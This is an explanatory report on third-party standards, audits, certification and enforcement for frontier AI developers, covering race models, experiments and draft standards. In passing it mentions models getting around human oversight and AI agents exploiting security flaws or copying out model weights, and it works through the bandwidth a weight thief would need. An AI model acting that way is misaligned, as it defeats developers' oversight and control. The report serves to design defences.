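# Third-party standards, certification and enforcement for advanced AI

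## What are third-party standards, certification and enforcement?

Third-party standards, certification and enforcement are a way of governing an industry through outsiders. An independent body sets the standards companies must meet, an independent checker assesses whether each company meets them, and someone with power over the companies penalises those that do not. A third party here is a private or public body independent of both the company it judges and that company's customers.

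Third-party enforcement can help rivals who don't trust each other to show restraint. Two competitors may both prefer to work more slowly and carefully, but neither will do so alone if it suspects the other won't, and neither can inspect the other to find out. An outsider with the power to inspect and punish both can hold them to the same rule. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes artificial intelligence (AI) companies as rivals of this kind: each has an incentive to build faster than its competitors, while making large AI systems safe is costly and difficult.

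### The chain of functions

The work divides into five jobs. One organisation can do several of them, though most mature schemes spread them out.

| Function | What it produces | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | A written requirement precise enough that someone else can check whether a company meets it | A legislature, a regulator, a private standards body, an industry association |
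| Checking compliance | Evidence from tests, inspections or audits | The company, its customers, a private auditor, a government laboratory |
| Certification | A third party's formal statement that a product, process or company meets the standard | A private certification firm, a public agency |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent and independent | A national accreditation body, an oversight board; a government may require it as a licence |
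| Enforcement | Fines, withdrawn certificates, lost licences, lost contracts, prosecution | A regulator, a court, the certifier, customers |

Private bodies write many of the standards that governments later enforce. Clark and Hadfield give an example from California, where a garage that repairs car air conditioning must own refrigerant-identifying equipment that meets a standard of the Society of Automotive Engineers, a membership organisation. The best-known standards body, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), writes standards but does not issue certificates, and tells companies to find an outside certification body.

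An audit is a systematic, evidence-based check of a company's claims or practices against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) distinguishes two activities within an audit. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Giving a model a thousand test questions is an evaluation, but it becomes part of an audit only when someone compares the results with a claim or requirement.

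The organization that assesses an AI system need not be the one that certifies it. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a system that a corporation builds, a consulting firm assesses and a government agency certifies, for the benefit of consumers deciding what to buy. The certificate gives people outside the company information from inside it. This matters most for what Cihon and colleagues call "Potemkin attributes", properties that outsiders cannot observe, such as whether a company tested its product thoroughly before release. However, a certificate is a statement that does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee, according to the field's international vocabulary, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces.

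Accreditation is a way to oversee the auditors themselves. One model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation that the US Congress established in 2002 to oversee audits of public companies. It sets standards for auditors, registers and inspects audit firms, and disciplines them for misconduct. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

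### How a toy reaches a European shop

European Union (EU) product law uses all five functions, and its toy rules are a short example. *Directive 2009/48/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), or the Toy Safety Directive, requires manufacturers to analyse a toy's chemical, physical, mechanical, electrical, flammability, hygiene and radioactivity hazards before selling it. (A new regulation replaces the directive on 1 August 2030.) The directive sets essential safety requirements and leaves the technical detail to European standards organisations, which write "harmonised standards". Manufacturers can prove safety in other ways, but the EU's *Conformity assessment* explains that those who follow the standards get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume the product meets the corresponding rules.

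If harmonised standards cover every relevant safety requirement and the manufacturer has applied them, the manufacturer checks its own production and puts the letters "CE" on the toy. No outsider has to examine the toy. The European Commission, the EU's executive, calls the CE marking "the manufacturer's declaration" that the toy satisfies the essential requirements.

The other route runs through a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to assess products. A toy must go to one in four situations:

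- no harmonised standard covers all the relevant requirements;
- the manufacturer has not applied the standard, or has applied only part of it;
- the EU has published the standard with a restriction;
- the manufacturer itself thinks that the toy's nature, design, construction or purpose calls for an outside check.

The notified body examines the toy and issues a certificate. It must review the certificate whenever the materials or manufacturing process change, and at least every five years, and must withdraw it if the toy turns out not to meet the requirements. If one notified body refuses to certify a toy, the manufacturer cannot get a certificate for the same toy from another. For goods in general, the European Commission tells manufacturers that they cannot check safety alone if a product presents higher risks. Even when an outside body checks the product, the manufacturer signs a declaration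 of sole responsibility for it.

The toy rule requires outside examination where settled standards are missing. Frontier AI has few such standards, so the same logic would require outside examination of every advanced model. But a notified body without a harmonised standard can still judge a toy against the essential requirements in the law. An AI auditor needs something equivalent, and Brundage and colleagues call a meaningful set of standards critical to auditing.

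Notified bodies are overseen too. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), each member state appoints a single national accreditation body, or uses another state's if having its own would not make economic sense. Accreditation is the preferred way for a notified body to prove its technical competence, though not the only one. According to *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, EU law treats accreditation as a public, non-commercial task. Unlike certifiers, accreditation bodies may not compete for customers.

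The last step is market surveillance, in which national authorities check goods already on sale. They can demand the technical file behind a toy, normally within 30 days, and if the manufacturer does not supply it, they can make the manufacturer pay for a test by a notified body. These checks reach only a small part of the market. Ashton reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, and that the Commission considers surveillance "insufficient". The EU's alert system for dangerous non-food products logged 4,671 alerts in 2025, 16% of them for toys. When authorities examined imported toys and small electronics on four large online marketplaces in spring 2025, 55% broke the rules. They had picked goods with a particular risk of failing, so the figure is a poor guide to toys in general. It still suggests that a system built on self-declaration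 depends heavily on later checks.

### Who checks, what they check, and whether anyone has to agree to it

Specialists classify checks by the checker's relationship to the company being checked. In a first-party check, the company examines itself, as most toymakers do. AI developers do this when they report on their own compliance with their published safety frameworks, which are documents that say how they will assess and limit catastrophic risk.

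A second-party check is one that a customer makes on a supplier. Clark and Hadfield point to Nike, Apple and Walmart, which write rules on quality, workplace safety and child labour into their supply contracts. They also describe two schemes in the Bangladeshi garment trade that followed a fire at the Tazreen Fashions factory in 2012 and the collapse of the Rana Plaza factory in 2013. American retailers such as the Gap agreed on safety standards for their suppliers and set up a joint facility to inspect the factories, but the retailers remained in charge. European retailers such as H&M accepted enforcement by outside arbitrators, under a board that included union representatives and had a chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. The European scheme had a third-party element because it bound the buyers as well as the factories.

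A government acts as a customer when its defence ministry tests an AI model before buying it, and as a third party when its regulator tests the same model on the public's behalf.

Audits also differ in what they cover. A model audit examines what one AI system can do and how it behaves. A company audit also examines the organisation around the model, including who can access the model's files, how staff use unreleased systems, and who decides that a system is safe enough to launch. Brundage and colleagues argue for the wider kind, on the grounds that risk arises from software, computing hardware and management together, and that a model can cause harm without being released to the public. They call judging the whole from one tested component an "abstraction error". Their case is strong for security and internal use, which no test of a released product can cover. However, a company audit needs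 far more access than a model test, and developers have trade secrets to protect.

Schemes can be voluntary, mandatory or a mix of both. A toymaker, for example, must meet the safety requirements but may choose whether to use the harmonised standard. A voluntary standard can also become compulsory in practice once a large customer writes it into contracts or a government will only buy products that meet it. Cihon and colleagues reviewed research on certification in other fields and found that mandatory programmes get higher compliance, while voluntary ones are sometimes more cost-effective. Voluntary schemes are weaker when companies are racing each other, because audits take time and money, and if only careful developers submit to them, those developers fall behind.

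### The companies and the risks at issue

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available, so the set of frontier systems changes as the technology advances. They also count companies that significantly extend an existing frontier model as frontier developers. Laws need a threshold that companies can measure in advance, so they use computing power, revenue or spending.

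The catastrophic risks are mostly of three kinds. People could misuse a model to carry out large cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model could cause very large damage by behaving in ways its developer never intended, including getting around human oversight. And thieves could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and run it without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors look at self-harm and emotional dependence on AI. Those harms are serious, but most proposals for binding outside control are meant to address the catastrophic risks.

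### How the idea came to AI

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), a report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early and detailed case for using international standards to reduce risk from advanced AI. Cihon feared that countries competing to attract AI companies would loosen their rules in turn. The report proposed working through existing international bodies such as ISO, which had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries. Public commitments to a shared standard could also help otherwise disconnected laboratories learn something about how their rivals work. Such standards are formally voluntary, so Cihon looked to treaties, national laws and government purchasing to enforce them. Cihon acknowledged that market forces alone would not lead companies to adopt standards for fundamental research, and that the leading AI laboratories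 most concerned about risk were largely absent from the standards committees then at work.

Clark, then at OpenAI, and Hadfield, of the University of Toronto, proposed a different division of labour, called a regulatory market, in a paper that later authors usually date to 2019. Government sets the outcomes that companies must achieve, and licensed private regulators compete to oversee the companies, each of which must hire one. Clark and Hadfield distinguish this from self-regulation, in which industry picks its own goals and answers to no public authority for them. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, built a mathematical model of a regulatory market to find out which payments would make the private regulators do their job well.

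A 2021 paper by Cihon and colleagues surveyed existing and planned AI certification programmes, including one that the government of Malta had already launched. It drew on management research to identify two ways certification fails. In the first, a company holds a certificate without meeting the criteria. In the second, which better auditors cannot fix as they can the first, the company meets every criterion but the problem the scheme was supposed to solve persists because the criteria were wrong.

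In January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues published their design for auditing whole companies, most outside assessments of frontier AI still relied on publicly available information and products. Since August 2026, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers.

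## Why might competing AI developers take less care than they would all prefer?

AI developers may need an outside enforcer because two separate problems can lead each of them to take less care than they would all prefer. First, a developer that hurries bears only part of the risk it creates, and the rest falls on its rivals and the public. Second, outsiders cannot see which developers are careful, so being careful earns no reward.

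### Shared danger and hidden care

Suppose skipping a month of tests could cause an accident that costs the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. A developer that considers only its own losses will count a tenth of the harm.

For the largest catastrophes, the incentive to take care may be weaker still. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, in which a disaster would hit every racer no matter who caused it. A company that expects its rival to build an equally dangerous system faces the same risk whether it goes first or second, so the risk gives it no reason to wait, and waiting would lose it the prize.

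In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that once the market is large enough, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more firms also makes things worse, because more of the total goes into speed.

Developers can end up taking too little care when customers cannot see how careful they are, even if nobody outside the sale is at risk. Suppose careful development adds $10 to the cost of a service, and customers would pay $15 more for a service they knew was carefully developed. If they cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, they pay both the same price, and the careful developer earns $10 less on each sale. Both developers then take less care, although customers and developers would all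 be better off with a careful service priced between $10 and $15 higher.

The two problems can also occur together. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe companies that use AI agents without checking their output, because checking takes scarce human time. These companies keep the gains, while others bear much of the risk. A developer that skips tests is in much the same position, although the paper is about the output of AI systems rather than the conduct of developers.

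When customers cannot see how much care a developer takes, a credible certificate can let them pay for the care they value. Certification does less to reduce dangers that extend to other people, because customers will pay to protect themselves but not strangers. Reducing those dangers requires penalties for carelessness, which in turn require a way to detect it.

### More teams, and more knowledge of one another

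*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. Lowering its safety therefore makes a team more likely to win, but also makes disaster more likely if it wins.

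The safety level teams choose also depends on the range of capability, μ, and on enmity, *e*. The larger μ is, the less a team gains by cutting safety. Enmity runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind a rival winning, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or full safety if that number exceeds 1. Doubling the number of teams can therefore halve each team's safety level.

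The model's formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because it helps teams judge when cutting safety is worth the risk. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes that gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. More teams usually mean more danger, but extra teams can lower the risk slightly if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

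This result is about what developers know of their rivals' capabilities, not how careful those rivals are. An auditor that published how close each developer was to a breakthrough might speed up the race, while a certificate showing only that a developer met a safety standard would give rivals much less to react to. However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a later model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep choosing how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The results probably differ because teams in the older model choose only once, so they cannot respond to a rival's restraint with their own.

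### A race between two firms

A simpler race shows where private and joint interests part. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, let firms choose between safe and unsafe development. Skipping safety makes a firm *s* times as fast, but it then avoids disaster only with probability *p*, and a disaster wipes out its winnings. Set the prize, divided by the time a safe firm needs to win it, to 1. Ignore the direct cost of safety and the income earned along the way, both of which are small if the prize is large and near. Each firm's expected payoff is then:

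| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe firm gets** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe firm gets** | *ps* | *ps*/2 |

Two safe firms do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 is more than *ps*/2, or equivalently if *p* is below 1/*s*. If skipping safety makes a firm 1.5 times as fast, *p* must be below two thirds, so the firms are jointly better off with safety whenever the risk of disaster is above one third.

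If its rival is unsafe, a safe firm gets nothing, so a firm always does better by being unsafe too. If its rival is safe, a firm still does better by being unsafe as long as *ps* exceeds 1/2, which holds for risks below 67%. Between 33% and 67%, the firms therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by being unsafe whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both been safe.

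When the risk is above 67%, the firms face a problem of trust. Each does best by matching its rival, so either safety or recklessness can last. Game theorists often ask which choice in such cases is risk-dominant, meaning the better bet for a firm that thinks its rival equally likely to do either. Safety is risk-dominant if 1/2 + 0 is more than *ps* + *ps*/2, so *p* must be below 1/(3*s*). With *s* at 1.5, that means a risk above 78%. Han and colleagues also simulated a population of firms that imitate their more successful peers, and such a population tends towards the risk-dominant choice.

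Each firm's own interest therefore conflicts with the firms' joint interest when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. (The 2023 preprint by Bova and colleagues, which builds on this race model, prints both conditions with the inequality reversed.) Below 33%, the firms are jointly better off racing, and Han and colleagues warn that regulating them would do harm. Above 78%, fear of disaster leads each firm to act safely without a regulator.

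The 33% figure counts only the racers' own winnings, which is a serious omission for a technology that could harm millions of bystanders. If a disaster also causes outsiders losses equal to the value of the prize, it is better overall for both firms to be safe once the risk exceeds about 17%. If outsiders lose ten times the prize, that threshold falls to about 3%. The firms' choices stay the same because they don't bear these added losses, so in the second case they take too little care whenever the risk is between about 3% and 78%.

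More competitors also widen the conflict. Han and colleagues found that with many teams in the race, the zone in which firms voluntarily behave safely disappears, because it becomes more likely that at least one team is reckless and wins. Reciprocity does not help much either. They included firms that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move, a strategy that sustains cooperation in many repeated games. When the prize is near, including these firms did not change the boundaries, because an unsafe firm's early lead is enough to win.

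### What a checker changes

Bova and colleagues added a checker to this race. In the simplest case, the checker catches each unsafe firm with probability *q* and halts it completely. The payoffs become:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe firm gets** | 1/2 | *q* |
| **Unsafe firm gets** | *ps*(1 − *q*) | *ps*(1 − *q*²)/2 |

A safe firm now wins the whole prize whenever the checker stops its unsafe rival. An unsafe firm earns something only if the checker doesn't catch it, and it does best if the checker catches its unsafe rival instead.

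Safety is risk-dominant once 1/2 + *q* exceeds *ps*(1 − *q*) + *ps*(1 − *q*²)/2. If the risk of disaster is 50% and *s* is 1.5, then *ps* is 0.75 and the condition reduces to 3*q*² + 14*q* − 5 > 0, which holds when the detection rate *q* is above one third. With these numbers, a detection rate above one third also makes safety the better choice whatever the rival does.

So a checker need not catch every offender, or even most of them. Each halt takes the prize away from an unsafe firm and gives a safe one the chance to win it, so it works on the incentive from both sides. The required rate falls as the danger rises, because fear of disaster does more of the work:

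| Risk of disaster (*s* = 1.5) | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 41% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 24% |
| 70% | 12% |

The checker needs a higher detection rate when the public's losses are counted. Deterring haste takes a detection rate of about 53% at a 17% risk and about 58% at a 3% risk, so the lower risk requires a better checker.

A weaker penalty also calls for better detection. Bova and colleagues mostly assumed that a caught firm continues at half the speed of a safe one. Under that assumption, a detection rate of around 60% brought the firms' choices closest to their joint interest. Much higher rates also stopped firms from taking risks that they would jointly have preferred to take.

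These percentages are not targets for real audits, because the thresholds depend on the level of risk and the speed gained by neglecting safety, both of which Bova and colleagues call highly uncertain. The calculation also assumes that firms know how good the checker is before they choose, and that the checker has reason to look hard, which depends on how it is paid. Finally, it assumes that a halt comes before the race ends, so a regulator that detects a violation but takes two years to act has a *q* close to zero.

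### People and language models in the race

The theory predicts that players will respond to the size of the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested this with 471 people recruited online, 340 of whom completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned them more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

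Only winners, including those who tied, risked losing everything. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time had half that chance. The earnings below are for an average race of nine rounds, and the last column gives the share of Unsafe choices from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Earnings each if both always choose Safe | Earnings each if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
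|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

At the highest risk, two consistently careful players would have earned more than eight times as much as two consistently reckless ones, yet players chose Unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, but found no difference. Players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe play either. The 10% group did choose Unsafe significantly more often, but that comparison is less reliable because the researchers added the group months later and its members came from a different mix of countries.

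The rules help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. The smallest lead takes the whole prize, so a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, that move carries a 10% risk of losing everything but raises a player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. One Unsafe move can therefore be tempting even when playing Unsafe in every round would be ruinous.

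Players' choices were most clearly related to their opponents' choices. In the simpler statistical models, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high when the opponent had just done so. This correlation doesn't establish causation, because earlier moves by both players shape every later one, but it is consistent with the concern that developers are more likely to take shortcuts when a competitor does.

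The experiment provides weaker evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, although the effect may well be real. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis in advance, and the result is just statistically significant if the model includes each player's first move (p = 0.048) but not otherwise (p = 0.113). In a model without interactions between the variables, the estimate points in the opposite direction.

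In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues ran the same two-player game with seven language models (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, the models' share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The share was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 56% for people. Most of the models kept to a few of the patterns of play that the researchers identified, while people used all of them.

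These figures are weak evidence of how AI companies behave or how safe the models are. Telling a model that its company's executive liked risk, rather than avoided it, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a different, smaller model, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Han co-authored the two-firm race, the checker model and both experiments, so outside researchers still need to test this work.

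### Is AI development this kind of race?

All these games are heavily simplified. Their players cannot talk, sign agreements or build a reputation. The two-firm race allows only two levels of care, and both experiments leave out harm to the public. In the games, safety work only slows a player down, but a real developer may sell more of a product that behaves reliably. Bova and colleagues acknowledge disagreement about whether safety and capability are separate.

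The most important assumption is that the race has a finish line. In a second version of their race, Han and colleagues put the final prize so far away that earnings along the way mattered more. Safe firms then came to dominate unless the risk of disaster and the chance of an unsafe firm being found out were both low. Where individual and joint interests conflicted, firms took more care than was best for them as a group. If AI turns out to be a long-running market with no decisive winner, the case for outside enforcement depends less on the race and more on harm to the public and the difficulty of seeing how much care firms take.

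The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the standard explanation for why companies keep building something that might destroy humanity, which is that they are in an arms race. The two-firm model gives the essay's title some support. It produces a prisoner's dilemma only for risks between 33% and 67%, and developers who believed the risk was higher would have reason to hold back if they trusted their rivals to do the same.

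Others doubt that the United States and China are both racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the contest between the two countries as a narrative that has taken hold in America. In 2024 a commission created by Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They still worry, because a country that acts as if it is in a race may start one, and they expect such a race to weaken safety practices.

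Some direct testimony suggests that competition affects how careful AI companies are. Several prominent safety researchers who left leading AI laboratories in 2024 cited concerns that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. They were well placed to know, but their departures do not show how careful the companies would have been without rivals.

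The doubters' argument affects what an outside body would have to do. If developers would be careful as long as they trusted their rivals to be, it might be enough for the body to reliably show each developer what the others were doing. But if each developer gains by taking less care whatever the others do, information alone will not prevent it, and the body needs the power to stop or penalize a developer.

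## What would an AI safety standard require, and who should write it?

A body with the power to stop or penalise a developer needs a rule for when to act. A process standard requires a company to follow a documented procedure. A performance standard requires the company's product to pass a defined test, and an outcome standard requires the company to keep a risk below a set level. A conformity standard requires only that the company keep the promises in its own safety framework.

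### What each kind of standard can miss

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a process standard for AI. Hadfield and Clark (2023; journal version 2026) explain in *Regulatory Markets* that it requires a company to adopt a responsible AI policy, set objectives such as fairness, assess its systems' impacts against those objectives, and log how the systems behave. An auditor can easily check whether a company has done this. But the company chooses the objectives and how to measure them, so even a careless company can comply if it keeps good records.

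Performance standards are much more specific. Under Canada's toy rules, a soft toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Hadfield and Clark describe a comparable Chinese rule for chatbots. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse. It must also refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer, which prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

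A model can pass such a test and still be dangerous. If it answers a random 5% of forbidden questions, someone who asks 14 has a better than even chance of getting at least one answer. Attackers also search for wording that gets around the safeguards. And a developer that compiles the questions itself, as the Chinese standard requires, can train the model to pass.

A test may also measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, gives the example of a test with questions about pathogens. A high score might show that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, or only that it can answer microbiology questions.

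An outcome standard specifies a required result without fixing the test in advance. Hadfield and Clark suggest one for biological weapons that would require an assessor to have "high confidence" that the best available attacks on a model cannot make it increase non-state groups' ability to produce certain biological agents. A panel of experts would decide what counts as high confidence and which attacks are the best available, so the tests could change without a change to the rule.

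Outcome standards work best when the outcome is common enough to count. A regulator can compare the accident rates of self-driving cars, but it cannot wait for AI catastrophes to happen and then count them. To show with 95% confidence that a model's annual chance of causing a disaster is below 1 in 1,000, a regulator would need about 3,000 disaster-free years of operation. In practice it would have to infer the risk from tests, so an outcome standard would have all the problems of a performance standard.

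Conformity standards have a different weakness because they can reward companies for promising little. Suppose one developer promises to have an outside laboratory test every major model for biological risks, but misses one test. Its rival promises only to "consider" outside testing and never arranges any. An auditor who checks only whether companies kept their promises must fail the first developer and pass the second. Once certificates become valuable, every developer has a reason to weaken its promises.

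Some existing safety commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether a developer has broken them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 4% for how well it set a risk tolerance. The framework ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the term, and referred to bringing risk to an "acceptable" level. It gave no criteria for accepting the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The paper acknowledges that the science is immature, but argues that the company will operate with some risk tolerance anyway and could state what it is.

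Conformity checks are still useful where a public authority sets a minimum for what a framework must promise. The six companies in the White House's AI accord have agreed to put "minimum internal standards" for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. If each company writes its own minimum, an auditor will again be checking the company only against promises it chose for itself.

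### A requirement against stolen weights

The theft of model weights shows how far careful drafting can go. "Protect the weights with appropriate security" is not a checkable requirement, because two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same company. A checkable version might say:

1. The developer keeps a current list of every system that stores the full weights, and of every person, program and AI agent that can read them.
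2. Those systems connect only to approved destinations, through a gateway that records all traffic.
3. Nobody can export the weights or add a destination without the approval of two named officers.
4. The gateway cuts off any connection that sends out more than 1 gigabyte in a day.
5. Twice a year, an outside team with an ordinary employee's access spends 30 days trying to copy out a dummy file as large as the weights. The developer fails if the team succeeds.

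The numbers are only illustrative, but several of the controls resemble those in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The agencies advise developers to use strict lists of permitted network connections, monitor the gateway and restrict channels through which AI agents could copy model weights. They also advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit security flaws.

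An auditor could check the first four clauses from system settings and logs. The traffic limit is meant to slow the theft of model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. A thief using one connection would need more than five years to copy it, but a thief with 100 connections would need only 20 days. A cap on total traffic would not solve this for a popular service, because a billion ordinary answers a day at 2 kilobytes each also come to 2,000 gigabytes. The auditor would therefore have to judge whether the developer can tell stolen weights from ordinary answers.

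The break-in test clearly shows whether that team could break in during those 30 days, but a foreign intelligence service could spend two years trying and recruit an employee. A clean record is also weak evidence, because copying leaves the original in place and the developer may never notice the theft.

Weight security is one of the easier risks to write a standard for, because it builds on decades of work in cybersecurity. Biological misuse is harder, and the central quantity there is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. NIST is still taking comments on a draft about how to evaluate uplift, with a deadline of 22 February 2027.

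### How much risk is acceptable?

Every standard involves a decision about how much risk to accept, even if that decision isn't stated. Examples include China's 5% allowance for forbidden answers and the choice of 30 days for a break-in test.

The international guide for writing safety standards, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. An explicit limit for AI might therefore require a model to have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people. That would allow up to 100 expected deaths per model. Some people would accept this risk for a technology that could cure major diseases and others would not, and no test can settle their disagreement.

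The standard also has to specify whether the risk limit applies to each model or to all models combined. If five developers each release four models a year, and each model independently carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing a disaster, the chance of a disaster is about 0.2% from one year's releases and about 2% from ten years' releases. A regulator that wants to limit the total risk must decide how much of it each developer may contribute.

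Regulators must also choose a baseline. The biological weapons rule concerns the *increase* in what people can do, which depends on whether the comparison is with a search engine or with last year's AI models. Suppose each new model raises a malicious group's chance of success by 5% over the previous model. Each increase might be small enough to pass, but after ten models the group's chance would be 63% higher than at the start.

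General-purpose models make the job even harder. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that risk management normally starts from a product's intended use, but a frontier model has countless uses, and what it can do depends on the prompts and tools people give it. The paper adds that most AI risk standards predate frontier AI and address narrower systems, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their models.

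Developers are poorly placed to set the risk limit themselves because, as in the two-firm race, they may gain from taking a risk that is far too high when bystanders' losses are included. So the people who bear the risk need a say in how large it may be.

### Who is writing standards now?

By December 2026 several bodies had produced texts that bear on advanced AI:

| Text | Writer | What it mainly contains | Status in December 2026 |
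|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and its electrical counterpart | Management procedures | Published in 2023; voluntary |
| EN 18286 | The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | Quality management procedures for the AI Act | In force since October 2026 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies, academics and civil society groups, led by the EU's AI Office | Commitments on testing, risk management and disclosure | Published in 2025; voluntary |
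| Key practices for AI incidents | Three US agencies | Procedures and some specific technical controls | Published in October 2026; voluntary |
| Practices for evaluating uplift | NIST | Measurement methods | Draft |
| Reports on safety frameworks | Frontier Model Forum | Descriptions of what members do | Not a standard |

None of them sets a maximum level of catastrophic risk that every frontier developer must stay below.

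The European standards are late. The standard-setting process began in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Adam Leon Smith's newsletter attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the need for consensus on an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements in the AI Act that no existing international work covered. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes what they called an exceptional step, taken in October 2025 to speed up the work. If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, they skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version.

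EN 18286 covers quality management for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, so it does not fill the gap for frontier models. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it "one of the first building blocks" of a set of standards that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

The code of practice is therefore the main European text for the most capable general-purpose models. Its first signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Hadfield and Clark stress the companies' commitments to publish more about how they test their models and which outsiders they work with. Until harmonised standards arrive, companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which matters more now that the European Commission can fine them.

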